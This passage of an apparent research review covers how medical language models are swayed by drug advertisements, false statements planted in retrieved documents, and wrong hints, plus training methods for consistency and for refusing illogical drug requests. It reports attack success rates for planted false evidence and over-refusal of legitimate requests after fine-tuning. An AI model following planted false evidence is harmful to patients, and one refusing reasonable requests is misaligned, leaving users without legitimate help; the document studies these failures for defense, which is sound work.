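Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested a more realistic kind of added text. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes their study, which appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* on 11 November 2026. Twelve models from companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic chose treatments for patients in 33 physician-written cases. Each case appeared either alone or directly after a real, clearly labeled drug advertisement.

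The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. Of every 100 responses that would otherwise have recommended something else, the advertisement changed at least 19:

(47.6 − 35) / (100 − 35) = 19%

In four cases, the models never chose the advertised drug without the advertisement and always chose it with the advertisement.

An ordinary accuracy score could miss this effect, because many of the changes were from one medically appropriate treatment to another. The advertisements did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or clearly inferior drugs, but a patient might still get a more expensive drug for no medical reason. The models mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a sample of written responses, so users would often have no sign of its influence.

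As Shryock describes it, the comparison does not separate the effect of an advertisement's persuasive content from the effect of mentioning the drug's name. A plain factual sentence about the same drug would be a good control. The study also did not examine whether the recommendations changed what doctors prescribed or what patients decided.

### False evidence in retrieved documents

In a RAG system, the misleading text may come from documents that the developer has told the model to use. Even accurate documents can make a model's answers worse. When Vishwanath and colleagues added excerpts from a standard medical textbook to MedQA questions, the change in the models' accuracy ranged from −10.3 to +1.9 points.

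In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of an error in one of the documents given with a question. They used 1,000 English and 1,000 Chinese MedQA questions, each with passages that included support for the correct answer. They then edited one statement to support a wrong answer option and left everything else the same.

The models received one of two instructions about the documents. The strict version told them to use the documents as the main source of truth, even if the documents seemed mistaken. The soft version told them to prefer their own knowledge if the documents conflicted with well-known facts.

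The main measure is the misleading rate:

Misleading rate = questions on which the model switches to the planted answer / questions it answered correctly without documents

It is a stricter version of the attack success rate because it does not count switches to any other wrong option. The table gives the results for English.

| Model | Misleading rate, strict (%) | Misleading rate, soft (%) | Accuracy with genuine passages, strict (%) | Accuracy with genuine passages, soft (%) |
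|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.7 | 8.2 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| GPT-5.6 | 21.4 | 9.8 | 96.8 | 95.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.6 | 10.4 | 86.3 | 84.2 |
| Average of seven large models | 24.0 | 11.1 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 38.4 | 21.9 | 86.3 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.7 | 24.3 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| Search-R1 | 52.6 | 43.8 | 83.3 | 85.7 |

The strict instruction raised the misleading rate for all 15 systems in both languages. Search-R1 and three similar systems, all trained to answer questions using a search engine, followed the false evidence most often. Their misleading rate averaged 40.1% even with the soft instruction. Their training may have made them more likely to rely on search results, but they differ from the other models in too many ways to be sure.

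The choice of instruction depends on how often the documents are wrong. For the seven large models, the strict instruction gained an average of 1.9 points with genuine passages. With false ones, it raised the misleading rate by 12.8 points. The models had answered about 88% of the questions correctly without documents, so this is a loss of about 11.2 points over all questions. The two effects balance when false evidence appears in this share of cases:

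1.9 / (1.9 + 11.2) = 15%

If the evidence is false less often than that, the strict instruction leads to more correct answers. This threshold is approximate because the effect of the strict instruction with genuine passages ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored lower with genuine passages than without any (88.9%).

Six people checked samples of the edited passages, and 88% of the English medical ones met all the criteria for a valid edit. The difference between the two instructions was slightly larger when the researchers counted only valid edits, so faulty edits do not explain it.

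### When a change of answer is reasonable

A model that follows a false document under the strict instruction is doing what the developer asked. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, explain that a medical model should usually follow the evidence it receives, but that this evidence may contradict what the model has learned or its safety rules. A document may also contain a new guideline that the model has never seen. The best models in *RAG-Stress* rejected the planted answer about four times out of five even under the strict instruction, but a model that rejected real updates that often would be a poor choice for a hospital.

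Advice from people raises the same problem. Suppose a model is right with probability p and a clinician is right with probability q, independently of the model. If they disagree and one of them is right, the chance that it is the clinician is:

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

When a model that is right 91% of the time disagrees with a clinician and exactly one of them is right, the probability that it is the clinician depends on how accurate the clinician is. If their errors are independent, the probability is 28% for a clinician who is right 80% of the time and 65% for one who is right 95% of the time. The model should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. In MedQA-Followup, the suggested option is always wrong, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect robustness score.

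A fair test therefore needs statements that a well-informed model can recognise as false or irrelevant. The sentence about the parrot and the claim about TIPS clearly meet this standard, but some other MedMisBench statements do not. One is that a dye used for a scan caused the patient's kidney injury, a claim about the patient's history that general medical knowledge cannot disprove. Another describes a hospital's own sepsis protocol, and a model has no access to that hospital's rules.

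The clinical panel found that the original answer clearly remained correct in 84.3% of the cases it reviewed and that the added statement was clearly false in 73.0%. Unclear statements cannot explain the whole effect. Suppose they make up 27% of the benchmark and every one of them changed a correct answer. The attack success rate for the clearly false statements would still be:

(51.5 − 27.0) / 73.0 = 34%

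A fair test should also include statements that support the correct option. Hong and colleagues switched off some of the parts of a model that direct its attention. This raised average accuracy from 40.8% to 58.8% when the added sentence was misleading, but lowered it from 78.5% to 32.9% when the sentence pointed to the correct option. The models had become more likely to avoid whatever option the sentence mentioned. Blocking attention to the whole sentence gave about 65% accuracy in both cases, as expected if the models ignored it. Training models to resist wrong hints could create the same bias if the training data never include correct hints.

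MedMisBench contains the material for such a test, because each question comes with a true sentence supporting the correct option. Zhou and colleagues gave models this sentence only alongside the false ones. Researchers could present it alone and measure how many wrong answers it corrects. A model that accepted most of the true sentences and rejected most of the false ones would be responding to the content of the claims.

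## Training that made answers more stable

Researchers can use reworded questions and false hints to train a model as well as to test it. The simplest method trains the model on several wordings of a question, each paired with the same correct answer. Other methods penalise the model for treating two wordings differently. The logical-form training for emrQA indirectly encouraged the model to treat paraphrases alike, while newer methods do so directly. Most of the experiments below used small open models from 2024 to 2026, because such training usually requires access to a model's weights.

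### One extra wording for each patient

In *RetiJev*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters to make decisions about eye patients. The models read a note about the patient and a question, then score each option and choose the highest-scoring one instead of writing an answer.

One of their tasks is to apply published grading rules. For example, the grade for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, depends partly on how many haemorrhages there are in each quarter of the retina. The researchers produced the training notes in four steps:

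1. A program chose the patient's findings, often close to a cut-off such as 20 or 21 haemorrhages, and calculated the correct grade.
2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash turned the findings into a standard clinical note that did not mention the grade.
3. The same model wrote a reworded note, following two instructions chosen for that case, such as spelling out numbers or describing the left eye first.
4. In a separate call, the model extracted the findings from each note. The researchers kept the note only if every required value matched the original.

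The last step is a stricter check than a similarity score. A note that changed "21 haemorrhages" to "about 20" might look similar to the original but would fail.

In a pilot with three grading systems, Liu and colleagues trained one 0.8-billion-parameter model on standard notes only and another on the standard notes plus one reworded note per case. They also tested two larger systems, Qwen3.8 27B and a commercial decision model called Jev 1.13, without training them on the task. The table gives accuracy in percent.

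| Test notes | Trained on standard notes | Trained on standard and reworded notes | Qwen3.8 27B | Jev 1.13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.6 | 99.9 | 87.2 | 92.7 |
| Reworded by the same generator | 83.0 | 99.5 | 84.7 | 93.1 |
| Reworded by an unseen generator | 78.1 | 97.4 | 83.3 | 92.0 |

Training on the extra reworded notes removed nearly all of the loss from rewording and did not lower accuracy on standard notes. But the model trained only on standard notes lost up to 21.5 points when the notes changed, while the untrained systems lost at most 4. Much of the loss therefore came from training on a single style of note.

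The second model was also trained on twice as many notes. Training the first model on two standard notes per case would make the comparison fairer by separating the effect of new wording from that of more text.

Liu and colleagues included reworded notes in the training data for all their final models, which cover 11 grading systems. On notes from the unseen generator, Qwen3.8-Flash, these models scored 95.9–97.3%. Both generators received the same paraphrasing prompt, so this test used a new generator but the same type of rewording. On a harder test that combined cases near a cut-off with clinical shorthand and findings from earlier visits, accuracy was 89.8% for the smallest model and 96.3% for the largest.

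RetiJev provides good text-only evidence, but only for a narrow task. All its patients are synthetic, the questions follow fixed templates, and the tests use grading rules that the models had already trained on. The results do not show that an extra wording of each case would help as much with MedQA vignettes, where no program can calculate the correct answer.

### Why training for consistency alone fails

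In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) trained MedGemma 4B on yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays without using the correct answers, rewarding it whenever it gave two paraphrases the same answer. They expected the model to settle on the correct answer to each question, but it learned to answer "yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

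The reason lies in the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. Let p be the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" on the original question, and q its probabilities on the paraphrase. The consistency loss is:

L_consistency = ½ [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)]

D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. The formula doesn't depend on the correct answer or require the model to use the X-ray. A model that always says "yes" with the same confidence has a loss of zero, as does one that is always right and consistent. A model can probably learn to favour "yes" on every question more easily than it can learn to recognise which wordings mean the same thing.

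Sadanandan and Behzadan therefore added a second term, which depends on the correct answer y:

L = L_consistency + λ [−log p(y) − log q(y)]

They set λ, the weight of the new term, to 1. To see the term's effect, suppose the correct answer is "yes" for one patient and "no" for another, and each question has one paraphrase. The table gives the average loss for three possible models.

| Model | Consistency term | Accuracy term | Total |
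|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of the right answer in one wording, 60% in the other | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 99% sure of "yes" every time | 0 | 4.62 | 4.62 |
| 90% sure of the right answer in both wordings | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The second model looks as good as the third and better than the first with the consistency term alone, but it is by far the worst with both terms.

The researchers trained the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones. For a table of weights W, it learns two narrow tables, A and B, and uses:

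W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

The rank r is the width of the narrow tables, and α scales their effect. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, which has a million weights, LoRA with a rank of 16 trains only 32,000. Sadanandan and Behzadan used this rank in five of MedGemma's 34 language layers and trained about 0.1% as many weights as the full model has. They trained on 500 pairs of paraphrases about X-rays from Boston.

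| Test questions | Flip rate before (%) | Flip rate after (%) | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 158 questions | 14.6 | 4.4 | 84.2 | 82.3 |
| Valencia, 250 questions | 13.6 | 7.8 | 66.4 | 69.4 |

On the Boston questions, the number of flips fell from 23 to 7. The model also gave three fewer correct answers, which could easily be due to chance. The correct answer was "yes" for half of the questions and "no" for the other half, so an accuracy of 82.3% means the model was not giving the same answer to every question.

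The model's confidence also became steadier. Rewording a question typically changed the odds the model gave to "yes" by a factor of about 5 before training and about 1.4 afterwards. A flip rate doesn't count such changes when the probability of "yes" stays on the same side of 50%.

The flip rate also fell on the Valencia questions, which use another hospital's X-rays, but by less. The results after training are slightly uncertain, because neither 7.8% nor 69.4% of 250 questions is a whole number. The training and test paraphrases both came from PSF-Med, so the experiment does not test an unfamiliar style of rewording.

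Sadanandan and Behzadan chose the five layers because one of them contained the feature that responded to how a question was phrased. In a separate comparison on 355 validation questions, however, training the first 11 layers made the model's confidence even steadier. Training any of three groups of layers removed every flip on those questions. They did not report accuracy for this comparison, so it is unclear whether training the early layers would be better overall.

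Liu and colleagues also used a consistency loss in RetiJev, for clinical decisions such as which test to order next. The loss compares the model's current probabilities with a running average of its earlier ones for the same case. The model learns from the correct answers at the same time, which guards against collapse. Adding the loss raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.3% on 4,625 decision questions. On 164 diagnosis questions, accuracy rose from 65.9% to 68.9%, which is only five more correct answers.

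These gains are weak evidence that the consistency loss itself helped, because accuracy also rose by half a point on the grading questions, where the loss did not apply. Liu and colleagues did not report how often rewording changed the model's decisions, so the experiment doesn't show whether answers became more stable.

### Training five layers or all of them

In the PSF-Med study, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared two versions of MedGemma 4B on much larger sets of chest X-ray questions. One version had LoRA weights in the same five layers, and the other had them in all 34. The flip rates below count each paraphrase separately.

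| Version | Boston accuracy (%) | Boston flips (%) | Valencia accuracy (%) | Valencia flips (%) | Hanoi accuracy (%) | Hanoi flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.3 | 6.7 | 59.0 | 13.1 | 57.2 | 12.7 |
| LoRA in five layers | 89.9 | 4.2 | 82.1 | 7.5 | 74.7 | 8.5 |
| LoRA in all layers | 84.3 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 10.3 | 53.5 | 5.8 |

The version with LoRA in all layers had the lowest flip rates in Boston and Hanoi. But it answered only 40.0% of the yes-or-no questions from Valencia correctly, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing. A developer who compared only the Boston flip rates would have chosen this version over one that scored 82.1% in Valencia.

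Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that the version with more trained layers memorised patterns in the text. This would explain why it did badly on unfamiliar data while still giving fairly consistent answers. A stronger tendency towards "yes" or "no" could have the same effect, and both explanations could be true.

The 23-point gain from training five layers also needs explaining, since a similar adapter raised accuracy on Valencia questions by only 3 points in the smaller experiment. That experiment used equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. If one answer is much more common in the full Valencia set, a model could gain many points just by giving that answer more often. Reporting accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" questions would show how much of the gain came from better use of the X-rays.

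Changing the model's internal activity can also reduce flips without further training. Sadanandan and Behzadan switched off the phrasing-sensitive feature for every question, which lowered the Boston flip rate from 15.6% to 10.8% and accuracy from 78.2% to 76.9%. When they also rewrote every question in one fixed form, a method they had tested separately, the flip rate fell to 9.2% and accuracy fell by 2.1 points in total. Switching off a random feature had no effect.

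With the feature switched off, the model's answers depended slightly more on the image. Showing it another patient's X-ray changed 32.4% of answers, up from 30.8%, so the model did not become more consistent by ignoring the X-ray. The same check on the LoRA versions would help explain the poor result in Valencia.

Switching off the feature also lowered the flip rate on Valencia questions from 42.4% to 33.8%, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. These rates are probably per question, while those in the table are per paraphrase.

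### Giving paraphrases similar internal representations

In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined training on reworded questions with contrastive learning. They built RoMed, a set of 144,000 questions about X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and microscope images of tissue. Each original question has variants that change individual words, the sentence or the broader phrasing. The researchers used RoMed to train and test two versions of LLaVA-Med, a small medical model that accepts images.

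One of the method's two parts, which Jiang and colleagues call consistency learning, trains the model to give the correct answer to the original question and to three variants. Unlike the consistency loss for MedGemma, this requires correct answers from the start, so the model could not minimise the loss by always saying "yes".

The contrastive part works on the model's internal representation of each question, a list of numbers. Let h represent the original question, h⁺ a variant of it, and h⁻ an unrelated question from the same training batch. For each variant, the loss is:

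L = −log { e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / [e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(h, h⁻)/τ)] }

Here s measures similarity, the sum covers all the unrelated questions, and τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. The loss is small when a question resembles its variants much more than other questions. If the model represented every question identically, the fraction would be 1/(N + 1), where N is the number of unrelated questions, and the loss would be log(N + 1). This method therefore discourages the representations from collapsing.

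The table gives accuracy on yes-or-no questions for the version of LLaVA-Med built on the language model Phi-2.

| Source of the questions | Original, before (%) | Reworded, before (%) | Original, after (%) | Reworded, after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 79.8 | 63.9 | 88.2 | 81.4 |
| SLAKE | 86.5 | 71.9 | 88.5 | 82.7 |
| PathVQA | 90.4 | 64.1 | 90.7 | 82.8 |

Rewording the questions lowered accuracy by about 15 to 26 points before the new training and by 6 to 8 points afterwards. Scores on the original questions also rose.

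The contrastive term seems to have been essential. Training on the variants without it raised accuracy on reworded questions by less than 2 points, while the contrastive term alone raised accuracy by 3 to 11 points and the two together raised it by 11 to 19. Doubling the number of variants added less than a point.

This seems to conflict with RetiJev, where adding reworded notes alone was enough. The models and tasks are very different, but the quality of the rewordings may also matter. RetiJev's notes had to preserve every finding needed for the grade. In RoMed, GPT-4o wrote the variants and their answers, then checked that they required no extra medical knowledge. Jiang and colleagues do not describe a check by clinicians, so some variants may not be strict paraphrases.

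The paper's abstract reports a 50% improvement in consistency, but its detailed results show smaller gains on both measures. The coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation of a model's results on a group of variants divided by their mean, fell by roughly 9–30%. The mean absolute deviation from the average fell by about 18–28%.

Neither measure is easy to interpret. Suppose one model answers three of four variants correctly and another answers one of four correctly. Their results vary equally, but their CVs are very different:

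- Three right: 0.433 / 0.75 = 58%
- One right: 0.433 / 0.25 = 173%

The CV therefore falls when accuracy rises, even if the answers are no more consistent. The mean absolute deviation avoids this problem, but it cannot exceed 50% for answers scored 0 or 1. Some reported values are as high as 58.6, so they must use another scale. The smaller accuracy drops are clearer evidence that the method worked.

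The training and test variants came from the same process, so RoMed does not show whether the gain would hold for questions from another paraphraser. All of its questions also require an image.

### Training on paraphrases that cause errors

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) included a more demanding test in an experiment with general factual questions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to write difficult paraphrases. The model earned a reward for preserving the meaning and varying the wording, and a further reward if the paraphrase made another model wrongly answer a question it had originally answered correctly. The reward was zero if the judge, DeepSeek-V3, decided that the meaning had changed.

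The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on these paraphrases, using SimpleQuestions, a set of questions that each ask for a single fact. They tested it on SimpleQuestions and a different set, PopQA, with eight paraphrases of each question from each of four generators. The table gives worst-case accuracy across all the paraphrases that the judge accepted.

| Source of the test paraphrases | SimpleQuestions, before (%) | SimpleQuestions, after (%) | PopQA, before (%) | PopQA, after (%) |
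|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 6.1 | 16.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.7 | 18.3 | 6.1 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 6.3 | 18.7 | 7.9 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.8 | 19.1 | 9.2 | 12.9 |

The improvement held for unfamiliar paraphrasers and for a set of questions not used in training. It was smaller on PopQA, and worst-case accuracy remained low on both sets.

The training also lowered the share of questions that the model answered correctly in at least one wording, by 1 to 6 points. On SimpleQuestions with Hallucination-R1 paraphrases, the share it answered correctly in only some wordings fell from 32% to 19%. The model came to answer some of those questions correctly in every wording and others incorrectly in every wording.

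Yu and colleagues did not train a comparison model on ordinary paraphrases, so the results don't show whether deliberately difficult ones work better. It is also uncertain how well the method would transfer to medicine. A vignette full of symptoms and test results gives a paraphraser much more to change than a question about a single fact, and an error in one symptom or result could change the correct answer.

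### Recovering from a wrong first guess

Training a model to resist wrong hints requires different data, because the model has to keep the correct answer when part of the text supports another one. In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a hint that appears to come from the model itself. They began the model's reply with a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is B, but I am not sure", and let the model continue.

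The study used 12,609 questions from 11 collections, including MedQA and MedMCQA. A classifier sorted them into questions that mainly test knowledge and questions that mainly test reasoning. Its labels matched those of experts on about 81% of a test sample. It placed roughly two-thirds of the questions in the knowledge group.

The researchers compared two versions of HuatuoGPT-o1 8B. One had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce written examples of reasoning. The other also had reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and is rewarded for reaching the correct answer. The table shows their results on the knowledge questions.

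| Hint | Fine-tuned, accuracy (%) | Fine-tuned, relative loss (%) | With reinforcement learning, accuracy (%) | With reinforcement learning, relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | – | 56.9 | – |
| "I think the answer is…" | 23.2 | 59.0 | 43.3 | 24.0 |
| "My initial hypothesis is…" | 46.9 | 17.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| "Perhaps … is correct" | 42.2 | 25.6 | 50.6 | 11.1 |

The strongest hint lowered accuracy by 33.4 and 13.6 points. On reasoning questions, it caused relative losses (the accuracy drop divided by the original accuracy) of 73.7% and 38.4%.

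All three hints express a wrong guess with some doubt, so the large difference between them is a sign of sensitivity to wording. The version with reinforcement learning did better with every hint, although the two versions were almost equally accurate without one.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Thapa and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version themselves, after removing questions that overlapped with their tests, but used the developers' released model for the other. In a more controlled experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama 3.1 8B model on m23k, a set of about 23,000 medical questions with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, then trained it further on 7,627 hard reasoning questions using either method. The table gives accuracy on all the test questions, averaged over the three hints.

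| Training | Accuracy without a hint (%) | Accuracy with a wrong hint (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| m23k only | 56.1 | 45.3 | 19.3 |
| m23k, then fine-tuning on the hard questions | 56.8 | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| m23k, then reinforcement learning on the hard questions | 58.8 | 47.2 | 19.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on both sets, no fine-tuning | 54.3 | 37.3 | 31.4 |
| m23k with wrong hints added | 56.6 | 53.8 | 4.9 |

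Reinforcement learning was better than further fine-tuning on the same questions, but the relative loss was still no lower than the starting model's. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning gave the worst result. The results for Qwen2.5 7B were similar, except that reinforcement learning slightly reduced its relative loss, from 20.2% to 18.7%. The controlled experiment therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the HuatuoGPT-o1 comparison.

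Adding wrong hints to the training data helped much more. Each m23k example had a 25% chance of starting with a wrong guess, followed by the original reasoning towards the correct answer. The guesses were worded in nearly 40 ways, some of which cited a textbook or clinical guideline. The relative loss fell from 19.3% to 4.9% for Llama and from 20.2% to 5.0% for Qwen, and accuracy without a hint also rose slightly.

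But the three test hints were also on the training list, word for word. The experiment shows that a model can learn to recover from familiar hints on new questions, but not that it would resist an unfamiliar hint or false claims from outside the model, like those in MedMisBench.

The guesses in the training data were also always wrong, so the model may have learned to avoid any option named in a hint, as in the experiment by Hong and colleagues. Testing it with correct guesses would show whether it did.

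Thapa and colleagues combined both methods in their final models. BioMed-R1 8B, trained with wrong hints and then with reinforcement learning, scored 58.6% without a hint and 56.4% with one. Some larger general models were already fairly resistant to hints. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in 2025, scored 74.4% without a hint and 74.3% with one.

The researchers also tried retrieval, giving an untrained Llama 3.1 8B the two most similar examples from a set of solved medical questions. The best version raised the model's accuracy from 44.4% to 52.8%, slightly above the 51.6% the model reached by reasoning step by step. They tested retrieval only on ordinary questions, so its effect on resistance to wrong hints is unknown.

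### Learning to refuse illogical requests

A user may also ask for something that makes no sense, such as an explanation of why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, October 2025) tested five models from 2023 and 2024 on such requests. All five could match the brand names to the generic ones, but GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama 3 8B complied with 47.

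Changes to the prompt helped the larger models most. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the correct reason, while GPT-4o mini refused 31. Llama 3 8B also refused far more often, but usually without explaining that the two drugs were the same.

The researchers then fine-tuned the two smaller models on 300 illogical drug requests paired with clear refusals. They tested the models on 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, without any hint that refusal was allowed.

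| Model | Refused before training (%) | Refused after training (%) | Refused with the correct reason, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 100 | 79 |
| Llama 3 8B | 30 | 99 | 70 |

The gain also extended to requests about singers, writers and places, such as a request to compare a writer with their own pseudonym. This is good evidence that the models learned more than a list of drug names. But all the test requests relied on the same false assumption, that two names for one thing refer to different things. The results do not show that the training would help a model correct other false assumptions, such as a patient's mistaken belief about the cause of their pain.

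How often the trained models refuse logical requests is uncertain because the researchers tested only 20. After training, GPT-4o mini complied with 15 of them and Llama 3 8B with 12. The refusals included explanations that the requests might be unrealistic, and the researchers conclude that the training did not make the models refuse too much. But GPT-4o mini refused 25% of the requests, and with so few tested, its true refusal rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

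Scores on ten general and medical benchmarks, including US licensing exams, barely changed. Those benchmarks would probably not detect excessive refusal, because exam questions rarely give a model a reason to refuse. A larger set of reasonable requests, worded as much like the illogical ones as possible, would be a better test. For example, a model that refuses to compare acetaminophen with Tylenol should still explain how acetaminophen differs from ibuprofen.
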